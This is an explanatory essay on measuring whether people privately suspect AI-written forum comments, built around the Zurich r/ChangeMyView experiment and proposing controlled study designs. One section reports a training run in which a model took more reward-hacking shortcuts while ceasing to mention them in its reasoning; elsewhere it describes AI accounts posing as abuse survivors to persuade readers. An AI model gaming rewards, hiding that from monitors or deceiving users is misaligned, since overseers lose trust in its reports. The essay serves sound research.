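*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) makes the same argument about drug trials. In its hypothetical trial, 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others get better. If a questionnaire misses half of these improvements in both groups, it records 40% and 20%. The ratio is still two, but the difference falls from 40 percentage points to 20. Researchers can correct the difference by dividing it by the share of improvements that the questionnaire detects. AI evaluators would need to know *r* to make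 this correction, but they can use the ratio without knowing it.

#### Zero counts

If nobody accuses a human, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. With 478 comments of each kind and the figures above, researchers would expect about three accusations against the AI and one against a human, with a 38% chance of none against humans. If both counts are zero, the comparison provides almost no evidence about which material was more suspicious.

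*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists several ways to handle zero counts, such as reporting only the difference or applying a continuity correction, which adds a small number to each count. Researchers should use these methods with care here, because adding one half to two zero counts from groups of the same size gives a ratio of exactly one. That looks like evidence that people found AI and human comments equally suspicious, but the ratio comes entirely from the added numbers.

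#### People who voice only confident suspicions

The voicing rate also fails to cancel when people speak up only if they are confident. Suspicions about AI comments will usually be stronger, so people will voice a larger share of them. In the signal detection table, AI material arouses 2.4 times as much suspicion as human material if people suspect whatever they would have called "AI" on r/RealOrAI, but it draws 34 times as many accusations if they speak up only when very sure. Using the ratio of accusations to estimate the ratio of suspicions would then greatly exaggerate the difference.

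Voicing rates may differ for other reasons too. Some of the AI accounts in the Zurich experiment claimed to have survived sexual violence or worked with its victims. Readers who doubted such a story might have been more reluctant to call its author a bot, which would make *r* lower for those comments than for ordinary human ones. Comparing the AI comments with a control arm would then underestimate how much suspicion they raised.

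Because *r* is probably small, a small absolute difference in it between groups can matter a great deal. If people voice 5% of their suspicions about human comments but only 2.5% of those about AI comments, the estimated ratio of AI to human suspicion will be half its true value. Unequal detection affects even well-recorded medical outcomes to some extent. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates studies that detect 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high or 4% too low, depending on which group had better detection. There was almost no bias when detection was equally good in both groups and there were no false positives.

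#### Accusations without suspicion

Some people call others bots as an insult, without believing it. Let *q* be the share of people with no suspicion who make an accusation anyway. The voiced rate becomes

*v* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses an equation of the same form for diagnoses in medical records, where the recorded cases are a mix of people who have the disease and healthy people whose records wrongly show it.

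In the earlier example, 12% of readers suspect the AI, 4% suspect humans, and 5% of those who are suspicious say so. If 0.5% of the readers who aren't suspicious make the same accusation as an insult, the voiced rates become 1.04% and 0.68%, and the ratio falls from three to about 1.5. Insults matter this much because readers so rarely voice genuine suspicions. The same number of insults would distort a measurement less if it caught nearly every genuine suspicion.

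Cappelleri and Chambers found a large effect of this kind in a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). Based on a questionnaire, 48% of the men who took the drug seemed to have normal erectile function after 12 weeks, compared with 14% of those who took a placebo, a ratio of about 3.5. When they corrected for the questionnaire's error rates, which they knew from an earlier validation study, the ratio rose to almost 19, because most of the apparent successes in the placebo group were probably errors.

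Such corrections need accurate error rates. In a second analysis of the trial, the published error rates implied that a negative number of men had failed to improve. An evaluator who borrowed a voicing rate from another study could also get an impossible result. If 3% of users accused an AI and the borrowed rate was 2%, the estimated share of suspicious users would be 150%.

### Which way the findings err

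In a study without a control arm, unspoken suspicion normally makes the AI seem harder to detect and its deception more successful than they really were, because anyone who saw through the AI but said nothing is counted as fooled.

Unspoken objections can inflate the measured persuasion rate, depending on how researchers calculate it. Suppose that 1,000 people read an AI's argument, 100 say that it persuaded them, 300 object to it and 600 say nothing. The rate is 10% among all readers and 25% among those who responded. If good manners prevent 200 of the objections, the rate among those who responded rises to 50%, while the rate among all readers stays at 10%. Researchers who count all readers avoid this error, but they can still overestimate persuasion if people say they agree just to be polite or to end the conversation. Measured rates therefore usually overstate persuasion, but they may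 understate it when people are too embarrassed to admit that an AI changed their mind.

Accusations made for social reasons can also reverse the other two errors. Suppose that 2% of a forum's users suspect an AI account and a fifth of them say so. Of the users who don't suspect it, 3% call it a bot anyway because they dislike its politics. About 3.3% of users then accuse the account, which is more than the share who suspect it, even though most suspicions were never voiced. An evaluator who took the accusations at face value would overestimate how easily people detected the AI and underestimate how many it deceived. This could realistically happen on forums where "AI slop" has become a general term of abuse.

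### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork when they can record what someone does separately from what they say about it. This is rarely possible with a private suspicion, but Google managed it with an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to this written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended.

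During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

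If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The voicing rate fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80 even though the total rose, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Words related to shortcuts declined much more steeply than the number of mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model also used fewer such words when it did mention one.

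A trained model is only partly comparable to a person who follows a social norm. A forum user who obeys a rule against accusations normally still has the suspicion, knows they are withholding it, and can tell a friend or a moderator. Training changes the model itself. It may have learned to take shortcuts without producing any reasoning about them, so there may be no hidden reasoning for researchers to recover. People can also speak freely as soon as a rule is lifted, but removing a penalty after training does not undo what the model has learned.

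## Study designs that separate what people think from what they may say

A private suspicion leaves no record, unlike the shortcuts that Google's model took, so researchers who study people have to create one. They can ask people in private, change the rule about speaking up, or give people a piece of information and see who mentions it. Each method has its own errors, so a good study needs more than one method.

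### Private questions after the interaction

The simplest method is to question each person alone, on a screen, after the discussion. The questions run from general to specific: what the study was about, whether anything seemed odd, whether anyone in the discussion might have been an AI, and, if so, which account. Someone who mentions AI at the first or second question thought of it without being prompted. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* put each question on its own page so that the most specific one could not influence earlier answers.

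Researchers who ask people whether they were suspicious have to decide which answers count as suspicion. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, a review of these questions, proposes a definition for research settings. In *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, four raters scored interview answers from 0 (not suspicious) to 2 (highly suspicious), and a fifth settled ties. A comment like "he sounded a bit robotic" could express suspicion or just be an insult, so AI evaluators should set their scoring rules before they read any answers.

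Interview questions can also separate people who missed a problem from those who noticed it but did nothing. Labhardt, McKillop and colleagues (2025), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, invited 13 students to a staged party where actors performed the warning signs of a sexual assault. Interviewers first asked what the students had liked and disliked. If a student did not bring up the actors' behaviour, the interviewer mentioned concerns about something uncomfortable in the room and asked whether the student had noticed it. This follow-up reveals some people who noticed but had not said so, but it also tells students what they should have seen.

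In a January 2025 experiment reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) placed 680 Americans in groups of five on a site resembling Reddit, where they held three ten-minute discussions. Only some groups had an AI writing tool. Afterwards, participants rated the other members of their group, starting with how positive and polite they were. Near the end, they answered "Do you think the user is a bot?" and a question about AI assistance, both with a "don't know" option. In the groups without a tool, participants thought that 13.8% of the others had used AI, compared with 38% to 44% in the groups with one.

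Participants could report a suspicion without starting a public argument. But the higher figures don't show that participants recognised AI text, because people given a tool could guess that the rest of their group had it too. The researchers had also asked everyone about AI on social media before the discussions, so even the groups without a tool had AI in mind.

Asking people whether they were suspicious could itself create suspicion. In *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, researchers told some participants that the study had deceived them, then asked whether they had been suspicious. Being told this did not increase the suspicion they reported. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), however, readers judged a message's writer more harshly when they learned that the writer might have used AI. The two results are compatible if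 a hint changes how people read a text but has little effect on what they later say about their earlier thoughts. Researchers should therefore avoid mentioning AI in the instructions where they can, and ask afterwards what people thought at the time.

A useful check is to ask the same questions in a study that involves no deception. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, Krasnow and colleagues did this with more than 600 people, so any deception these people suspected was a false alarm.

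The larger problem is that people also hide things from researchers, even on a private computer questionnaire, as the experiments with tipped-off participants showed.

### Payment for correct identification

Researchers can pay people for correctly naming the AI, which may give them enough reason to speak up despite politeness or indifference. But if wrong accusations carry no penalty, people do best by accusing someone whenever they have any chance of being right.

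*Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Werewolf to a small replica forum, with five groups of five people. One player in each group secretly spread falsehoods, and after each of four rounds the group voted on who it was. If most votes went to the right person, the other players earned about $2 each. The groups picked the right person outright in five of the 20 votes, and that person tied for first in one more. One player in each group was openly the moderator, so choosing at random among the other four would also have been right about five times.

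Players often accused people with unpopular opinions. In one group, a player suggested voting for a different person each round, which would guarantee a payment at some point, and the others eventually went along. Because that group voted to collect the money, its votes didn't show whom anyone suspected.

Paying each person separately removes the reason to take turns, and a penalty discourages guessing. If a correct accusation earns *g* and a false one costs *l*, a person who wants to maximise their earnings should accuse only when the probability of being right is above

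*l* / (*g* + *l*).

With a gain of $1 and a loss of $3, that is 75%, so milder suspicions would disappear from the data. To keep them, researchers can ask for a probability *p* that the account is an AI and pay, in dollars,

1 − (*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the account is an AI and 0 if it is not. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% earns the most on average by answering 30%.

Payment also turns readers into detectives, so the paid question should come after the unpaid ones.

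### Human comments under the same conditions

In a study with a human control arm, researchers randomly assign each thread an AI comment or a human one and keep the delays, account histories and questions the same. The control arm shows how often people suspect humans. If people who suspect a commenter are equally willing to say so in both arms, taking the ratio of the two accusation rates cancels out the voicing rate, which is the share of suspicions that people voice.

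People can suspect humans of being AIs often enough to matter in an evaluation. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its human counsellors. In 1.5% of them, the client voiced suspicion that the counsellor was an AI. If clients voiced suspicion in 1.5% of an AI's chats on that helpline, the AI would have done no worse than the humans.

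The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. A helpline that introduced an AI in March and compared it with the previous June would have seen suspicion more than triple, even if the AI aroused no more suspicion than a person. The control arm therefore has to run at the same time as the AI arm. It should also match the AI's manner where possible, since clients became suspicious when counsellors left questions unanswered, repeated themselves or replied slowly.

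The human-written material also has to be realistic. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment compared AI discussions with ones crowdworkers had written for the study. Their own study used real Reddit threads and gave the AI versions the same length and structure.

A human control arm introduces error if the humans secretly use AI. Shah and colleagues could not rule out that individual counsellors did so, although the helpline forbids it. Some clients may also have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages. Both problems would inflate suspicion of the human writers and make the AI look better by comparison.

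### Random assignment of the rule

Researchers can test whether a rule silences people by randomly assigning it. Participants join the same kind of discussion under one of three sets of instructions. The first forbids accusing others of using AI, the second doesn't mention accusations, and the third invites people to voice any suspicion. All three should say that the forum bans AI comments, so that every participant reads the word "AI" before starting.

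This design removes the differences between forums that make it hard to compare, for example, Hacker News with Wikipedia. But it adds the risk that people who receive an invitation will accuse someone just to be helpful. Each set of instructions therefore needs its own human control arm to measure how many extra accusations fall on humans.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) came close in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* by randomly varying a bot's label. In two chatroom experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, a bot called Alex joined groups of four or five and raised arguments they had missed. They presented Alex as an ordinary participant or a moderator, and in the second experiment they also varied whether they labelled it as an AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to how many arguments people used.

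A test of accusation rules could use this set-up and likewise assign whole groups to a condition. In classic research on peer pressure, which Vuk and colleagues cite, people conformed much less once one other person dissented. The first accusation in a group may similarly encourage others, so four accusations in one group are weaker evidence than one in each of four groups. The experiment would also need to be repeated, because when Vuk and colleagues presented the bot as an ordinary participant, it increased the number of arguments in their first experiment but not in their second.

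### Before and after a forum changes its rule

When a real forum changes its rules, researchers can compare the number of accusations before and after. Suppose a forum bans accusations and their number falls from 40 to 20 per 10,000 comments, while it rises from 40 to 60 on similar forums that didn't change their rules. If the first forum would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban removed about two thirds of its accusations rather than half. This design avoids the artificial setting of an experiment because the members are on a site they chose and care about.

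Researchers need the unaffected forums for comparison because voiced suspicion can rise quickly without any new rule, as it did on the helpline. The comparison cannot remove every error, though. Moderators often tighten a rule because accusations have surged, and the surge might have faded without the change. Members who like to accuse people may also move to another forum, possibly one of the controls. If moderators delete accusations under the new rule, researchers have to save comments within minutes of posting, or they will mistake deleted accusations for ones that were never made.

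There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for accusations of AI use. ChangeMyView's suspension of Rule 3 would be a poor test because it applied to a single post, and users learned about the bots from that same post. Stack Exchange's 2023 policy lasted only about two months and limited what moderators could do, not what users could say. A forum such as Science Forums, where an explicit ban has a known date, would be a better test if its moderators kept the posts they removed.

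### Reports, votes and other traces

People who say nothing may still report an account, downvote it, block it, look through its profile or leave. Researchers can count these actions without asking any questions, which could suggest ideas people didn't already have.

An experiment on a different kind of silence shows how useful such traces can be. In studies of "choice blindness", people choose one of two pictures, are secretly given the other, and often explain why they "chose" it. Researchers had taken the lack of protest as a sign that people did not notice the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. A computer made eight such swaps for each of 41 participants, using photographs, while a camera measured their pupils.

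The participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they correctly picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked few others. They reported 92% of the swaps either during the experiment or afterwards. Ten people had said nothing during the experiment but later identified about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of the ten explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

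Participants could have worked out afterwards which photographs the computer had swapped by remembering which ones they preferred. Their pupils are better evidence that they noticed, because they widened at the moment of the swap even when the person didn't mention it. But a simple test based on pupil size could tell swapped from unswapped photographs only 65.5% of the time. Physical signs like this can show that a group noticed something without showing which members did.

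Traces on a forum are harder to interpret. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, people in all four kinds of group with an AI tool used the "dislike" button more, and others could not see who had pressed it. Those who pressed it may have suspected AI or just found the comments dull. Votes can also be tactical. In the game by Lim and colleagues, one of the players spreading falsehoods relied on votes to promote a position while saying little. Reports with a specific "AI-generated" option are clearer, and a visit to an account's profile followed by a block is stronger evidence than either action alone. Researchers usually need the platform or its moderators to cooperate before they can see any of this.

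### Randomised response and list experiments

Some people won't admit a suspicion even on a private questionnaire, because the researcher will see their answer. Randomised response hides what each answer means. Participants roll a die that nobody else can see. On a 1 they answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and on a 6 they answer "no". On any other number they say honestly whether they suspected an AI. If a share *s* suspected one, the expected share of "yes" answers is

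*y* = 1/6 + (4/6) × *s*.

If 30% of people say "yes", then *s* = (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. The researchers learn how common suspicion was without learning who was suspicious.

The die also adds noise, so the researchers in this example need about three times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. The method depends on people following odd instructions. If everyone who rolled a 1 refused to say "yes" to something untrue, only about 13% would say "yes", and the estimate would be −5%.

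A list experiment doesn't need a die. Half the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I found the topic interesting", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I thought one of the users was an AI". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of people suspected this. But with 500 people in each half and answers typically about one statement away from the average, the 95% interval would run from roughly 8% to 32%.

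Nobody seems to have used either technique to measure suspicion of AI. They make most sense where an honest answer could get someone into trouble, such as among exam markers who let a dubious script pass. People on an anonymous forum may have little to fear from the researcher. Researchers could check this by asking half of the participants directly and the other half indirectly. If the indirect question revealed clearly more suspicion, that would show people were hiding it when asked directly.

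*Blissful (A)Ignorance* takes another indirect route by using people's impressions of a writer. Some readers learned that a human had written a message, some that an AI had, and some that either was possible. The researchers calculated how far the uncertain readers' average impression (*I*_U) had moved from that of the "human" group (*I*_H) towards that of the "AI" group (*I*_AI):

*p* = (*I*_U − *I*_H) / (*I*_AI − *I*_H).

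The result was 19.4%, as if readers saw about a one in five chance that an AI had written the message. This is an average, so it could reflect a few convinced readers or many mildly doubtful ones. Readers who were told nothing about AI seem to have assumed that the sender had written the message. That supports the rival explanation for silence, since these readers were not hiding a suspicion.

### Informed confederates and planted events

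AI evaluators could also measure the voicing rate directly, as the experiments with tipped-off participants did. A confederate could tell a random third of the participants that one account is a bot, and the researchers could count how many of those told say so in the discussion.

The result would probably overestimate how often people voice mere hunches, and it could be too low if people kept quiet to protect the confederate. If the message came from the forum's software instead, participants would have no confederate to protect, but they might assume that everyone had received it and that there was nothing to add.

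Another option is to plant something almost everyone will notice, such as the swapped photographs. Of the 302 swaps that people reported at some point, they mentioned 185 at the time, a voicing rate of about 61%. But only ten people mentioned the first swap at the time, while 31 identified it later. People spoke up more as the swaps continued, perhaps because they took the first oddity for their own mistake. A forum experiment could use the same design by having an account contradict its own life story in a single comment. If people behave similarly there, those who meet an AI only once, as most readers of the Zurich comments probably did, will be especially unlikely to say anything.

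### An easy exit and a "decline" option

Participants who want to stop interacting with an AI need a way to show that they do. Researchers can add a button for leaving the discussion and a "decline to answer" option for each question, and pay everyone in full whether or not they use them. Møller and colleagues let participants stop at any time but paid them only after the final questionnaire, which gave annoyed participants a reason to stay.

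The exit button lets researchers record some refusals that would otherwise have remained silent irritation. It also lets people collect the money and go, so the researchers should compare departures with those in a human control arm. Their analysis should include everyone they assigned, even those who left, just as Jabarian and Henkel kept job applicants who abandoned an interview in theirs. A short optional question at the exit ("Why are you leaving?") would help separate dislike of the AI from lack of time.

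### A covert forum study redone with consent

Researchers could redesign the Zurich experiment for a replica forum like the one Møller and colleagues built. Two of their three opening posts, about cats and basic income, already came from r/ChangeMyView.

The researchers recruit adults for a study of online discussion and tell them that some information will be withheld until the end. Each group has four participants and a fifth account. An AI writes the fifth account's comments in half of the groups, and a person with the same instructions and similar delays writes them in the rest. The researchers then randomly assign each group one of the three sets of instructions about accusations.

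They record four things:

1. Accusations in the discussion, saved as soon as people post them.
2. Private reports to a moderator.
3. Answers to questions that start in general terms and end with the probability that each account was an AI. An answer of 50% or more for the fifth account counts as held suspicion.
4. Departures, with the same questions offered to those who leave.

For the sample size, assume that 20% of participants suspect the AI. If 40% of these people say so when invited but only 10% do when the rule forbids it, accusations will come from 8% and 2% of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

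7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.08 − 0.02)² ≈ 203 people.

Members of a group influence one another, so each adds less information than an independent person would. If the correlation between members is 0.2, the number of people needed for each combination of author and rule grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 325, or 82 groups of four. The six combinations then require 492 groups, or 1,968 participants. Vuk and colleagues recruited more participants than that for their second experiment. Paying each person $9.50, as Møller and colleagues did, would cost about $18,700.

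The table shows what four possible results would suggest about suppression, assuming about 5% of participants privately suspect the human account under each rule.

| Private suspicion of the AI (forbidden / neutral / invited) | Participants who accuse it (forbidden / neutral / invited) | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% / 20% | 2% / 5% / 8% | The rule suppresses suspicion |
| 20% / 20% / 20% | 2% / 2% / 2% | People keep quiet for another reason, such as manners |
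| 5% / 5% / 5% | Under 1% throughout | The AI raises no more suspicion than a person |
| 5% / 10% / 20% | Under 1% / 2% / 8% | The instructions change how much people suspect |

The first result would be strong evidence that a rule can hide suspicion, and the third would count against that claim. The study could rule out differences in private suspicion of more than about 8 percentage points between two rules, but it could not show that private suspicion was exactly equal under both.

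Accusations may also spread suspicion to people who had none, which would make the first result look more like the fourth. Researchers could partly address this by asking participants when they first became suspicious and whether someone else raised the idea. Adding a condition in which people can accuse an account only in a private report would help more, because no other participant would see the accusation.

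The first result would also mean that 10% of people who suspect an AI say so under a ban. If that rate carried over to the real forum, at most about 6% of the 478 silent posts from Zurich would have come from authors who suspected the AI. That limit is much more informative than the silence alone.

### What the replica loses

The result may not carry over from a replica to the real forum. Participants on a replica have no reputation to protect, no friends among the regulars and no account that a moderator could ban, so they would risk less by breaking the rule than a ChangeMyView user. The experiment could therefore underestimate suppression. But people in experiments also tend to follow instructions, which could make the rule look more powerful than it is on a real forum. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

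The replica also limits the discussion to ten minutes and keeps everyone there throughout. People on a real forum can choose their own topics, think about a comment for a day, check the history of the account that posted it or never come back. Having people visit the replica over several weeks would solve part of this problem but cost more.

People may not identify bots much more accurately when they can talk to them. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, asked 1,095 people to pick out the bots in finished discussions, and they identified posts correctly 42% of the time. In an earlier experiment, people who took part in such discussions were also right 42% of the time. But both groups knew that bots were present, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people become suspicious on their own.

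Combining methods would give the most realistic evidence. Researchers can use a replica forum to estimate how strongly a rule affects what people say, and a real forum's records to count reports and deleted accusations.

### Consent, debriefing and moderators

Telling participants that some accounts are bots would meet the usual standard of consent but ruin a study of spontaneous suspicion. As a compromise, researchers in the redesigned study tell participants that some information is being withheld. This may make participants more watchful than they are on Reddit, but equally so in every condition.

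*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* explains that ethics codes allow deception only where honest alternatives are unfeasible. Researchers must also reveal the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. The Zurich researchers argued that people would behave naturally only if they were unaware of the study. But that argument doesn't justify a covert study if researchers can answer their question with a replica. It is stronger for questions they can't answer that way, such as how suspicion develops over months in a real community.

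Participants who close the browser early never see the explanation or the offer to withdraw. An exit button that leads to both would reach some of them, and researchers could message the rest through the recruitment service. On a public forum, many readers never post, so researchers can't find and debrief them all.

Labhardt and colleagues asked for consent again after telling students about the actors, and had a psychologist and a social worker available. They could delete a student's interview but not the student's part in the group video, so they promised not to use any reference to what that student had done. Forum discussions have the same problem because removing one person's comments leaves other people's replies to them.

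An agreement with moderators, like the one Foote and colleagues had, gives the community a say and can give researchers access to reports and removed comments. However, the moderators' permission is not consent from the users. Moderators who know which accounts are bots may also treat reports about those accounts differently, so one moderator could keep the list of bots while the others work as usual without seeing it.

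Apart from the stricter review that the University of Zurich promised, one proposal since 2025 is to replace human participants with simulated users run by language models, which Bouleimen and colleagues suggest could offer a safe way to test changes to social media. That would avoid deceiving anyone, but it would be a poor way to study suppression if simulated users voice objections that real people keep to themselves, as the simulated users did in Ivey and colleagues' interviews.

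### A checklist for claims that nobody noticed

1. Where did the researchers look for suspicion, and could they see private reports and deleted comments?
2. Did a rule, the interface or good manners discourage people from saying anything, and did they have anything to gain by it?
3. Did anyone ask them in private, with general questions first?
4. How often did people accuse humans in the same setting at the same time?
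5. Who is missing from the results because they left, deleted a thread or never saw the AI's comment?
6. How many separate people had a chance to object, and how many times did each of them meet the AI?
7. If only one suspicious person in 20 had spoken up, would the silence still support the claim?
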